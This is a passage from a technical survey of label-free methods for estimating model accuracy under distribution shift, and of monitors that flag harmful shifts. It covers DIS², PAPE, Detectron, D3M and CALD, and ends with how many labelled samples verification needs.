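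Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of source inputs agree on 75% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 80% of source inputs agree on 60% of target inputs. Each point lost on the source then goes with 1.5 points lost on the target. A network with a source accuracy of 86% would have an estimated target accuracy of 75% − 1.5 · 4%, or 69%. (The published method first rescales the percentages, which makes the relation straighter.)

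The accuracy line does not hold for some shifts, including certain artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and a change of hospital in Camelyon17, a tissue image dataset. The method also needs several networks of varying quality for the same task, which a team using a single model may not have.

### A bound instead of an estimate

Overestimating accuracy is usually more dangerous than underestimating it. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) measured how often existing methods overestimate accuracy. ATC did so on 71% of shifts, and average confidence did so on 90%. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell.

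Their own method, DIS², gives an upper limit on the error:

1. Train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs.
2. On held-out inputs, subtract the rate of disagreement on the source from the rate on the target. The result is the disagreement discrepancy, Δ.
3. Add Δ and an allowance for sampling error to the model's source error.

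With n_s source and n_t target examples, the limit is

error on q ≤ error on p + Δ + √( (n_s + 4n_t) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_s · n_t) )

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Suppose the source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 10,000 examples on each side and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 3.4 points, and the error is at most 8 + 22 + 3.4 = 33.4%. With 1,000 examples on each side, the allowance would be 10.7 points.

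The true labels also disagree with the model, at a rate equal to its error. DIS² assumes that the critic's disagreement grows from source to target by at least as much as that of the true labels, and the limit holds under this assumption. Critics are linear classifiers built on the network's features or outputs, and the researchers argue that the true labelling is unlikely to be worse for the model than the worst of these simple critics. They point out that real labels aren't chosen to defeat a particular model, or models in use would sometimes score exactly 0%.

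In the two-group example, the worst critic disagrees with the model only on B, whose share has grown by 30 points. Ignoring sampling error, the limit is therefore 20% + 30% = 50%. The older bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues gave 96% for the same shift. The new limit holds for both the covariate shift, where the error is 26%, and the label shift, where it is 14%. It fails if everyone in A is negative and everyone in B is positive, because the error is then 100%.

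Rosenfeld and Garg tested the methods on 11 image datasets. The first column of figures below gives the share of shifts on which a method did not overestimate accuracy, and the second gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Not too optimistic | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 |
| DoC | 17% | 10.6 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 |
| COT | 26% | 7.0 |
| DIS², critic uses all features | 100% | 28.1 |
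| DIS², critic uses model outputs | 99% | 14.9 |
| The same, without the sampling allowance | 76% | 8.9 |

Safer limits on the error are less accurate. With the critic that uses all features, the limit is on average 28 points away from the true error, so relying on it will mean treating many benign shifts as harmful. The version based on outputs is a better compromise between safety and accuracy.

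The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features look alike, because such training makes it harder for any critic to treat the two differently. Δ can then be small even if the model makes many mistakes. For these networks, the version based on outputs was safe on only 75% of shifts, compared with 13% for ATC.

The title includes the word "almost" because the proof doesn't make the bound any more certain than the condition it assumes. Apart from sampling error, the two are equivalent, as the paper acknowledges. But a user can at least start to assess the condition by thinking about whether a simple labelling could be worse for the model than the critic. The condition behind ATC is harder to assess.

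### Covariate shift in tables: PAPE

Researchers have since extended these ideas to measures of performance other than accuracy. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines importance weighting with confidence in a method called PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation). Białek and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

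To see why the combination helps, suppose a model gives the same score of 0.8 to two kinds of patient. In the source there are equal numbers of each, and 90% of the younger and 70% of the older ones are positive, so the score is calibrated. If the target contains only older patients, the score should be 0.7. PAPE proceeds as follows:

1. Train a domain classifier and turn its probabilities into importance weights.
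2. Use the weighted source labels to fit a new calibration, which maps each of the model's scores to the share of positives expected in the target.
3. Apply it to the target scores. Each "positive" prediction counts as right with the new probability, and each "negative" prediction with one minus that probability.

The same probabilities yield estimates of false alarms and missed cases, and therefore of measures such as F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives found). If the new calibration is off by at most α on average on the target data, the accuracy estimate is also off by at most α. The user can't check the size of the calibration error without target labels.

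Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks in 50 states. They trained models on 2015 data, used labels from 2016 to fit the estimators, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives average errors in units of the normal sampling variation of a batch. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points.

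| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| DoC | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Confidence calibrated on the source | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

A perfect method would still score about 0.8, because the accuracy of each batch varies by chance around its expected value. PAPE comes fairly close to that, but its lead over importance weighting is only 0.07 units, or about 0.06 points of accuracy, which would rarely change a decision. The F1 comparison is less fair to ATC and DoC, which were designed only for accuracy until Białek and colleagues adapted them to F1.

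ATC, which clearly did best on images, was barely better here than assuming no change. The two results are compatible, since the census models make yes-or-no predictions from tables and the shifts are mostly changes from one year to the next. Białek and colleagues warn that PAPE doesn't work under concept shift or where the source data doesn't cover the target data, and that it needs more labelled data as the number of features grows. The 959 combinations of dataset and model come from only 250 datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 959 independent tests.

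### Chest X-rays: good on accuracy, poor on precision

Doctors need to know what share of the patients a model flags are really ill. For a rare disease, this share, called precision, can fall sharply with little change in accuracy. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 patients. If the number of those 50 who are ill drops from 25 to 10, precision falls from 50% to 20%, while accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

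Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested whether the confidence methods can estimate such measures. They trained models to recognise three conditions on each of three large X-ray collections, and applied every model to the other two collections. They also modified ATC and DoC to treat positive and negative predictions separately. In their version of ATC, one threshold matches the source precision among positive predictions, and another matches the share of negative predictions that are right. Errors on the unfamiliar collections, in points, were:

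| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| DoC | 6.8 | 14.6 | 19.2 |
| ATC, separate thresholds | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| DoC, separate corrections | 3.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 |

Both forms of ATC and DoC estimated precision to within 1 point on new images from the collection that a model was trained on. It is hard to accept that the modified methods are reliable for precision after a shift, although the abstract calls them reliable. An error of 15 points could make a precision of 50% look like 65%.

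Flühmann and colleagues also created shifts of known strength. In one experiment, they added white bars to the edges of X-rays so that the bars coincided with the disease in 80% of the training images. They then changed that share in the test images. The model had learned to rely on the bars, so its accuracy fell as the share dropped. The accuracy estimates fell too, but not far enough, and they were too low when the share rose above 80%.

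The paper calls this a covariate shift, which is doubtful because the probability of disease for the same image can change. If an X-ray is ambiguous, the bars make disease more likely in the training data and less likely once the association has reversed. Garg and colleagues' proof for ATC avoids this problem because another feature fully determines the label.

In the other experiment, Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%. The estimates were accurate near the original share of 38% and got worse as the share rose or fell, especially for precision and F1. All the methods they tested use the model's confidence. They didn't test the confusion-matrix correction, although it is meant for this kind of shift. They recommend that hospitals also identify the kind of shift, which would help in choosing an estimator.

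### Knowledge from other models

The methods so far depend largely on the outputs of the model being evaluated, and that model may be wrong in ways its outputs don't reveal. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the outputs of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The foundation model is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and texts and can measure how well a photograph matches a class name.

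FRAP first rescales CLIP's scores so that its probabilities resemble those of the original model on the target. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on each image. Each image's score is the original model's agreement with this mixture, and a threshold set using source labels turns the scores into an error estimate, as in ATC. This works if agreement with the mixture tracks correctness equally well in source and target. If both models confidently make the same mistake, it can still be scored as a correct answer.

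Li and colleagues ran all methods on the same 18 combinations of dataset and shift. The average error was 6.5 points for FRAP with CLIP, 6.7 for COTT, 7.7 for COT, 8.5 for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence and 14.9 for disagreement between two models. FRAP and COTT were each the best method on six of the 18 combinations. FRAP's advantage of 0.2 points over COTT is small given that only FRAP has access to an outside model.

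When random numbers replaced CLIP's predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's, which also makes the gain look smaller. But using SigLIP as the outside model gave an error of 5.7 points with a fixed scale, lower than any other method's average, and 7.3 points with the automatic rescaling that FRAP normally uses. The error therefore depends a lot on the outside model and its scaling, and Li and colleagues leave open how to choose the model.

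The results from Li and colleagues also show why error figures from different papers aren't interchangeable. On shifts from MNIST to other digit datasets, they found an error of 2.0 points for average confidence, where Garg and colleagues had found 14.8. For ATC, they found 13.8 points, where Garg and colleagues had found 3.5. The two studies used different types of network, and Li and colleagues also included networks saved at various stages of training.

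*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaEvaluator, which learns from a pool of reference models whose accuracy is known on many shifted datasets. For each model and dataset, it learns to predict the accuracy from a numerical description of the shift. A short list of numbers specific to each model lets it adjust to a new model without retraining the whole system. It can therefore help a company choose between newly released models before anyone has labelled the company's data.

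This approach needs labels for the reference datasets but not for the target data, and it assumes that new models and shifts behave like those in the pool. For image classification, Pham and colleagues made the shifts by editing photographs, such as by changing the lighting or background, and removed edited images that no longer seemed to match their labels. This filter keeps the evaluator's training data clean but leaves little or no concept shift in it.

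### Can a method tell when its assumption has failed?

Some assumptions can be partly checked with unlabelled data. For importance weighting, a small effective number of labels shows that the estimate is mostly noise, and target inputs unlike any in the source data show that the overlap assumption fails.

The confusion-matrix correction can produce an impossible estimate. If the pneumonia model flagged 80% of a large sample, the correction would estimate that 117% of patients have pneumonia, which rules out label shift. This check would not detect the change caused by the new X-ray machine that doubled the false alarms, because the correction turns a flagged share of 22.5% into a plausible estimate of 21%.

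Agreement-on-the-line lets the user check whether the agreement rates of different pairs of networks form a line. If they scatter, the user has reason to distrust the accuracy estimate. A clean line is a weaker reason to trust it, because the match between agreement and accuracy is an observed regularity and not a law.

Rosenfeld and Garg offer a validity score for DIS², based on how quickly the critic learns to agree with the model on source inputs. Slow learning suggests that the critic has too few features to find the worst labelling, so the bound may be too low. They describe the score as far from perfect. Their direct test of the condition behind the bound confirmed the condition for more than half of their datasets and never refuted it, but the test requires target labels.

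The confidence methods have no comparable check on a single estimate. PAPE can produce a confidence interval, but it accounts for sampling noise, not for a failure of the covariate shift assumption. A user can compare estimates from several methods. A gap between them, such as 74% versus 86% in the two-group example, shows that the choice of assumption matters. Agreement is less informative because the methods can all be wrong together.

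This happens in the loan example, where this year's applications look exactly like last year's but fewer borrowers repay. The importance weights are all 1. The model approves the same share of applicants with the same confidence, and any two models agree as often as before. A critic can't disagree more on the target than on the source, so apart from the sampling allowance, the DIS² limit equals last year's error. Every method therefore estimates last year's accuracy, and none of the checks gives a warning.

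## Can a monitor raise the alarm only for harmful shifts?

An accuracy estimate leaves the user to decide whether to act. A monitor automates that decision by either raising an alarm or staying silent for each batch of target data. If it stays silent on a harmful shift, the wrong predictions continue. An alarm on a benign shift wastes the time of whoever investigates it, and after many false alarms people start to ignore the monitor.

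Most detectors have a guaranteed low rate of false alarms, usually 5%, but only when there is no shift. The user runs the detector on many batches of source data and sets the threshold so that 5% of the batches score above it. This guarantee doesn't cover benign shifts, so the detector may raise an alarm every time one occurs.

Suppose a monitor checks one batch a week for 50 weeks. Forty batches have no shift, eight have a benign shift, and two have a harmful one. A detector that responds to every shift and to 5% of unshifted batches raises about 12 alarms, two of them for harmful shifts. If it raised no alarm for three-quarters of the benign shifts, the total would fall to about six.

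### Detectron: can another model disagree?

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) proposed a monitor called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Like the critic in DIS², it trains a second classifier to contradict the model, but it uses the result for a test instead of a limit on the error:

1. Record the model's answers on the new batch.
2. Train a second classifier to do well on the source data while giving different answers from the model on the batch.
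3. Measure the share of the batch on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat this with batches of held-back source data, to learn how much disagreement is normal.
5. Raise the alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than, say, 95% of the source batches.

To encourage disagreement in step 2, the training penalises the second classifier for giving low probability to the classes that the model did not choose. If the model's answer is ŷ, there are C classes, and g(c | x) is the second classifier's probability for class c, the penalty is

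−1/(C − 1) · Σ_{c ≠ ŷ} ln g(c | x)

With two classes, this amounts to training on the opposite label.

The second classifier can rarely disagree with the model on inputs that resemble the source data, because wrong predictions there would lower its source accuracy. On unfamiliar inputs, it can predict almost any label. Disagreement therefore shows where the source data don't determine the correct label, but the model's prediction may still be correct.

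*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a region that it also classifies correctly. In the earlier example of animal photographs, suppose that 5% of the source photographs were taken at night, the model recognises the animal in every night photograph, and a new batch contains only night photographs. A second classifier that is wrong about every night photograph can still be 95% accurate on the source photographs. It disagrees with the model on the whole new batch, even though the model has made no mistakes.

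Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron on health survey records, leaving the first 1,300 records in each run unshifted. Given 1,000 of those records, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs. A test that works at the 5% level would have raised about 85, so either the calibration went wrong or the two samples already differed. With 2,000 or more records, some of them shifted, Detectron detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Because Detectron raised so many alarms on unshifted records, the experiment is weak evidence of how it handles benign shifts.

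### D3M: disagreement without retraining

Detectron needs the training data at hand and has to train a new classifier for each batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both by sampling. Krishnan, who worked on Detectron, is also a co-author of this paper. The method, D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), has three stages:

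1. Train. Build a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian, which means that it gives a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of one fixed set of scores. The model's answer comes from the average over that distribution.
2. Calibrate. Take a batch of held-back source inputs, sample many sets of answers from the distribution, and find the set that differs most from the model's own answers. Record the share of answers that differ. Repeat this for many source batches.
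3. Deploy. Compute the same maximum for each new batch, and raise the alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

Since only the last layer varies, the sampled answers tend to agree with the model. To get more variety, D3M flattens the class probabilities and draws each answer at random from them. As a result, the disagreement depends heavily on the model's confidence. Without the flattening and the variation in the last layer, an answer with a probability of 90% would change in one sample out of ten, and an answer with a probability of 60% in four out of ten. D3M is therefore likely to overlook confident mistakes, as the confidence methods in the previous section do.

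Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. The UCI Heart Disease records come from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of images for the CIFAR-10 classes, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals. The table shows the percentage of 50-example batches in which each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm level of 10%.

| Method | UCI Heart | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
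|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's outputs | 46 | 12 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |

Both disagreement methods did much better than the others on CIFAR-10.1, where the images have changed only slightly. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on UCI Heart. The paper lists this as a limitation.

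These three datasets can't show whether D3M stays silent on benign shifts. To test that, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, so any alarm would have been false. D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one gradual shift in one source of data.

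### What D3M's guarantees prove

The paper also proves guarantees for an idealised D3M that can search through every model whose source error is below a set limit. The proofs assume two classes and no concept shift, and they define a deteriorating shift by disagreement instead of harm. A shift is deteriorating if at least one of the models within the search disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. The night photographs meet this definition if the limit is at least 5%, even though the deployed model is as accurate as before.

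Harm does imply deterioration in this sense, provided that the true labelling is among the models in the search, because a deployed model whose error has risen disagrees with the true labelling more often than before. To infer harm from disagreement, the paper requires the rate of disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between source and target, and ε is an upper bound on source error. No real shift can meet this requirement, because disagreement between two models is an event, and its probability can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ.

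The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers only the benign shifts that allow no extra disagreement. The paper notes that a very flexible class of models can produce extra disagreement under most shifts. Modern neural networks are very flexible, so for them the guarantee may exclude most benign shifts.

### Predicting where the model errs

Amoukou and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Some models do badly on a few recognisable groups, and learning to identify those groups can be easier than learning the right answers. The estimated errors don't need to be accurate, as long as they are usually higher for the examples with the larger true errors. The method works as follows:

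1. Train the error estimator on labelled examples.
2. On other labelled source examples, choose one threshold for the true error and one for the estimated error. An example is flagged if its estimated error is above the threshold. At most 20% of flagged examples may have a low true error, and within that limit the thresholds should catch as many high-error examples as possible.
3. In use, track the share of flagged inputs since monitoring began.
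4. Raise the alarm when that share has risen by more than chance and the user's tolerance allow.

Write s for the share of inputs flagged in use. On the source, let a be the share of examples that are flagged but have a low error, and b the share that are flagged and have a high error. The alarm condition is

s − a − w_t − w_n > b + w_n + ε

where ε is the tolerance, and w_t and w_n are margins for sampling error in the target and source data. The margin w_t is valid at all times at once, so the user can check after every example without accumulating false alarms.

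Suppose 10% of source examples have a high error. The estimator flags 9% of all source examples, made up of 7.2% with a high error and 1.8% with a low one. In use, the flagged share rises to 13%. With margins of 1 point for the target and 0.5 for the source, the left side of the test is 13 − 1.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 9.7%, and the right side is 7.2 + 0.5 = 7.7% plus the tolerance. The monitor therefore raises the alarm if the tolerance is below 2 points. A more cautious version of the test counts all the high-error source examples on the right, which raises that side to 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% plus the tolerance and prevents the alarm.

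This method's false-alarm guarantee also covers benign shifts, provided that the share of flagged inputs with a low error, a, is no higher in use than on the source. A new camera could violate this assumption by taking slightly soft photographs that the model handles well but the error estimator treats as blurred. In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held about half the time. When it failed, a was often less than one percentage point higher in use than on the source. A user could correct for this excess if they knew its size, but measuring it requires target labels.

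The monitor has no matching guarantee of detecting harm. If the model starts to fail on inputs that the estimator rates as easy, the flagged share doesn't rise. It also doesn't rise in the loan example, where the applications look the same as last year's.

The team created 7,273 artificial shifts in four tables by leaving groups out of the training data and bringing them back later. Averaged over the four tables, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors, so the thresholds help.

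Shifts between US states and years were harder for the monitor. Models that predicted income from 2014 census data were applied to data from other states and from the years up to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The detection rate was low partly because any increase in error counted as harmful.

Because the monitor averages over everything since the start, a long period of good performance can also delay an alarm. Suppose that 10% of the first 10,000 examples have a high error, and then the rate jumps to 30%. Even with perfect error estimates and no sampling margins, the average takes about 1,100 more examples to pass 12%.

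### Adapting to some shifts and flagging the rest

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, draw the line between shifts elsewhere. Their monitor adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises the alarm for changes it can't adapt to, such as concept shift or inputs unlike any in the source. Unlike the other monitors here, it uses the true labels of target examples as they arrive. It is based on a betting scheme called a conformal test martingale:

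1. Score each new example by how badly the model did on it.
2. Compute a p-value, which is the share of earlier examples with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, every p-value is equally likely.
3. Start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on each p-value at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed.
4. Raise the alarm when the money reaches 1/α. For α = 1%, that is 100 units. If nothing has changed, the probability of ever getting there is at most α.

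The weighted version applies importance weights to the earlier examples. The p-values then stay evenly spread under a covariate shift, provided the weights are correct and the source distribution covers the target distribution.

In the two-group example, the covariate shift raises the model's error from 20% to 26%. The unweighted bets would eventually profit from the extra errors. The weighted version raises no alarm because its expected error is already 26%. That suits a system that adjusts its predictions to the new mix of inputs, for example by widening its prediction sets. But a user who tolerates an accuracy loss of up to five percentage points would want an alarm, because the loss is six.

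### CALD: a test for models that need no training

The latest of these methods is CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), which Nguyen and colleagues propose in *When to Trust a PFN*. The team includes Krishnan and Rabanser, the first author of *Failing Loudly*. CALD monitors prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which make predictions for tables. Developers train a PFN once on millions of artificial datasets. A user then gives it a labelled table and new rows, and it predicts the labels of those rows without further training.

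CALD also makes the network contradict itself, but it measures what this does to the network's performance on a fixed set of labelled source examples, the anchor set. It retrains only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into class probabilities:

1. Take a batch of 128 source examples and record the network's answers.
2. Retrain the decoder for 50 small steps. Each step tries to improve its predictions on the anchor set and to move it away from the recorded answers on the batch.
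3. Record the anchor loss, a measure of how badly the network now predicts the anchor labels. Restore the original decoder.
4. Repeat this for 50 source batches.
5. Do the same with a new batch, and raise the alarm if its anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the source values.

A low loss on the anchor set is the warning sign. If the batch is very different from the anchor set, the decoder can change its answers on the batch and still improve on the anchor set. If the batch resembles the anchor set, changing its answers on the batch also spoils those on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high.

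In mathematical terms, let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, the anchor loss changes in each step by approximately

−η · ( ‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ )

The inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is negative if the two goals conflict and close to zero if they are unrelated. Suppose ‖g_a‖² is 4, the learning rate is 0.001, and the gradients hardly change over the 50 steps. The anchor loss then falls by 0.05 if the inner product is −3 and by 0.2 if it is zero.

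A theorem in the paper shows that a sufficiently severe shift lowers the expected anchor loss if the features of the batch are nearly unrelated to those of the anchor set. The team checked this condition on ten benchmarks, and it failed on all of them. They also measured the conflict between the gradients directly and found that it was weaker on shifted data than on source data for nine of the ten. This supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee detection.

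### How CALD did on 14 datasets

The team tested CALD with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other detection methods. They left out Detectron and D3M, which require a classifier trained for the specific task. Seven of the datasets were ordinary tables, and the rest contained images or text that other networks had turned into lists of numbers. The team called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points.

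The table gives the percentage of batches that set off an alarm, with thresholds that allow a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data. A good monitor scores low in the first seven rows and high in the last seven. "Confidence" is a simple method based on the network's highest class probability, and MMD is maximum mean discrepancy.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy, points | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Confidence | MMD |
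|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes | +2.3 | 92 | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 8 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100 | 24 | 45 | 100 |
| Folktables | −3.1 | 2 | 58 | 47 | 100 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 73 | 3 | 37 | 46 |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 19 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
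| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 46 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 68 |
| UCI Heart | −15.6 | 71 | 71 | 74 | 100 |
| PACS | −27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The difference is clearest on Adult Income. The target data there consists of women, who less often have high incomes in these records, so a prediction of low income is correct more often. MMD and the confidence method raised the alarm every time, and CALD never did.

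With the better variant chosen for each dataset, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time, but a user can't know in advance which variant will be better. With TabPFN, CALD missed most of the shifted batches on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's decoder, which is about a tenth the size of TabICL's, is too small to pick up changes that affect only some groups. Both variants raised false alarms almost every time on Bank Marketing and Diabetes.

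The paper concludes that no other method balances missed harmful shifts and false alarms as well as CALD, but CALD's lead over the confidence method is narrow and comes entirely from one benign shift, Adult Income. Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, CALD with TabICL and the confidence method both had detection rates of about 95%. On the seven benign shifts, CALD raised false alarms 43% of the time and the confidence method 55%. Without Adult Income, the rates were 50% for CALD and 48% for the confidence method.

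The choice of learning rate also makes the results harder to trust. For each dataset and network, the team picked one of three rates using known shifted data, which a user facing a new shift wouldn't have. They report that a single fixed rate detects shifts about as well on average. But in four combinations of dataset and network where the shift was benign, CALD raised no alarm because the anchor loss usually rose instead of falling, and in all four the selection procedure had fallen back on the lowest rate. The choice of rate, rather than any sensitivity to harm, may therefore explain some of the cases where CALD correctly raised no alarm.

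CALD's false-alarm guarantee requires a learning rate fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the procedure used to produce the table. With 50 calibration batches and a 5% significance level, the guarantee limits the false-alarm rate to about 7%. Like most such guarantees, it applies only when there is no shift.

### Movement onto the model's mistakes

A lemma in the paper helps explain the false alarms. Let r(x, y) be the ratio of the target frequency to the source frequency for an input x with label y, and let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the model gets that example wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the source covers the target, then

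loss of accuracy = E_p[ (r(x, y) − 1) · ℓ(x, y) ]

where E_p is the average over the source. This is the earlier decomposition of the change in error in another form, and only the examples that the model gets wrong contribute to it.

Suppose a model misclassifies all blurred photographs and no others, and 10% of photographs are blurred both before and after a shift. Among the sharp photographs, the share of night scenes rises from 20% to 80%. Accuracy stays at 90%, but more than half of the probability has moved. CALD's anchor loss depends on how the whole batch relates to the anchor set, so it can react to the increase in night scenes.

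The team saw this in an artificial example with two features, where they could move the inputs along the boundary between two classes without causing any errors. CALD rarely reacted to a move of 0.7 standard deviations but raised the alarm for moves of 2.1 and 7.1. As harmful shifts grew stronger, its ability to tell shifted from unshifted batches rose steadily with the loss of accuracy.

The lemma doesn't by itself prove the team's claim that no monitor based on features can respond only to harmful shifts. If covariate shift held and the region where the model makes mistakes were known, a monitor could count only movement into and out of that region. The error estimator of Amoukou and colleagues is meant to do this. The obstacle is that the mistakes depend on target labels, which can change without any change in the features.

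The CALD paper also proposes a second check, which subtracts the network's average confidence on the new batch from the average probability it gives to the correct labels on the anchor set. The monitor raises the alarm only if this drop is large and the anchor loss is unusually low. The drop is close to the difference of confidences from the previous section, and it tracks accuracy only under similar assumptions about calibration. The extra condition can remove false alarms and never adds any, but it can also remove correct alarms when the network is confidently wrong.

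### Who sets the tolerance?

Whether an alarm was false depends on how much loss the user accepts. The limit of 4.8 points in the CALD benchmark comes from a statistical formula. With 1,280 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on sampling error) gives

√( ln(1/0.05) / 1,280 ) = 4.8%

This is the smallest drop the team could distinguish from chance with that many examples. With ten times as many, the limit would be 1.5 points, and four of the "benign" shifts would be classed as harmful, including the one on Bank Marketing. CALD's alarms there would then count as correct detections, even though the monitor and the shift would be the same.

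How much lost accuracy is acceptable depends on the harm that errors do in each application. One clinic might accept a loss of 10 points from a model that only decides which patients a doctor sees first, while another might accept no more than 2 from a model that rules out a disease. CALD, Detectron and D3M would give both clinics the same alarms, because their settings include a false-alarm level for unshifted data but no tolerance for lost accuracy. Raising the threshold makes them less sensitive, but nobody can tell how many points of accuracy a threshold corresponds to without labelled examples of past shifts.

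Amoukou and colleagues let the user set a tolerance for the share of predictions with a high error, but the calibration step sets the threshold for "high". For a model that predicts house prices, that threshold might be $50,000 when the lender using the model is concerned about errors above $20,000. The lender would have to fix the threshold at $20,000 first and then check on labelled data that the estimator can still find the errors above it.

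## How many labels does it take to know?

The label-free estimates and monitors all depend on assumptions that unlabelled data can't confirm. A team that picks target examples at random and labels them correctly doesn't need those assumptions. The share of these examples that the model gets right estimates target accuracy under covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. In the loan example, where every label-free method returned last year's accuracy, a few hundred loans with known outcomes could reveal the fall in accuracy.

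The sample does have to be random. Labelling only the most anomalous examples, as in *Failing Loudly*, gives the accuracy on a subgroup.

### What a random sample buys

If the model's accuracy is a, the number of labels that gives a 95% confidence interval of a ± w is about

n = 1.96² · a(1 − a) / w²

At 90% accuracy, 138 labels give an interval of plus or minus 5 points, and about 3,460 give plus or minus 1 point. Halving the width takes four times as many labels. The size of the target hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

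To detect a fall from accuracy a₀ to a₁ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, and to catch it four times out of five (80% power), the team needs

n = ( 1.645 · √(a₀(1 − a₀)) + 0.84 · √(a₁(1 − a₁)) )² / (a₀ − a₁)²

| True accuracy after the shift | Labels needed to detect a fall from 90% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 253 |
| 88% | about 1,470 |

These figures are for detecting a fall of any size when the source accuracy is known exactly. Showing that a fall exceeds a tolerance takes more labels. If accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80% and the team tolerates a loss of 5 points, distinguishing 80% from 85% takes 342 labels. Showing that a shift is benign also takes more labels than failing to find harm. If accuracy is still 90%, the team needs 283 labels for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%.

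### Rare classes and small groups

Suppose a disease affects 2% of patients, and a hospital wants to know, to within 5 percentage points, what share of those cases its model detects. If the share is about 90%, the hospital needs 138 patients with the disease, and it has to label about 6,900 random patients to find them. Checking a group that the hospital can identify from the model's inputs, such as patients over 80, takes fewer labels because the hospital can sample from that group directly. It can't sample directly from patients with the disease because someone has to diagnose them first.

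Checking many groups also increases the number of labels each group needs. With a 95% interval for each of 20 groups, one interval will miss the true value on average. For a 95% chance that all 20 intervals contain their true values, at the same width, each group needs about 330 labels instead of 138.

Han and colleagues worked out how this kind of cost grows for the class-conditional prediction sets described earlier. Each class needs its own threshold, which the user estimates from labelled target examples of that class. With K classes and an accepted error of ε in each threshold, the total number of labels grows in proportion to

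K · log K / ε²

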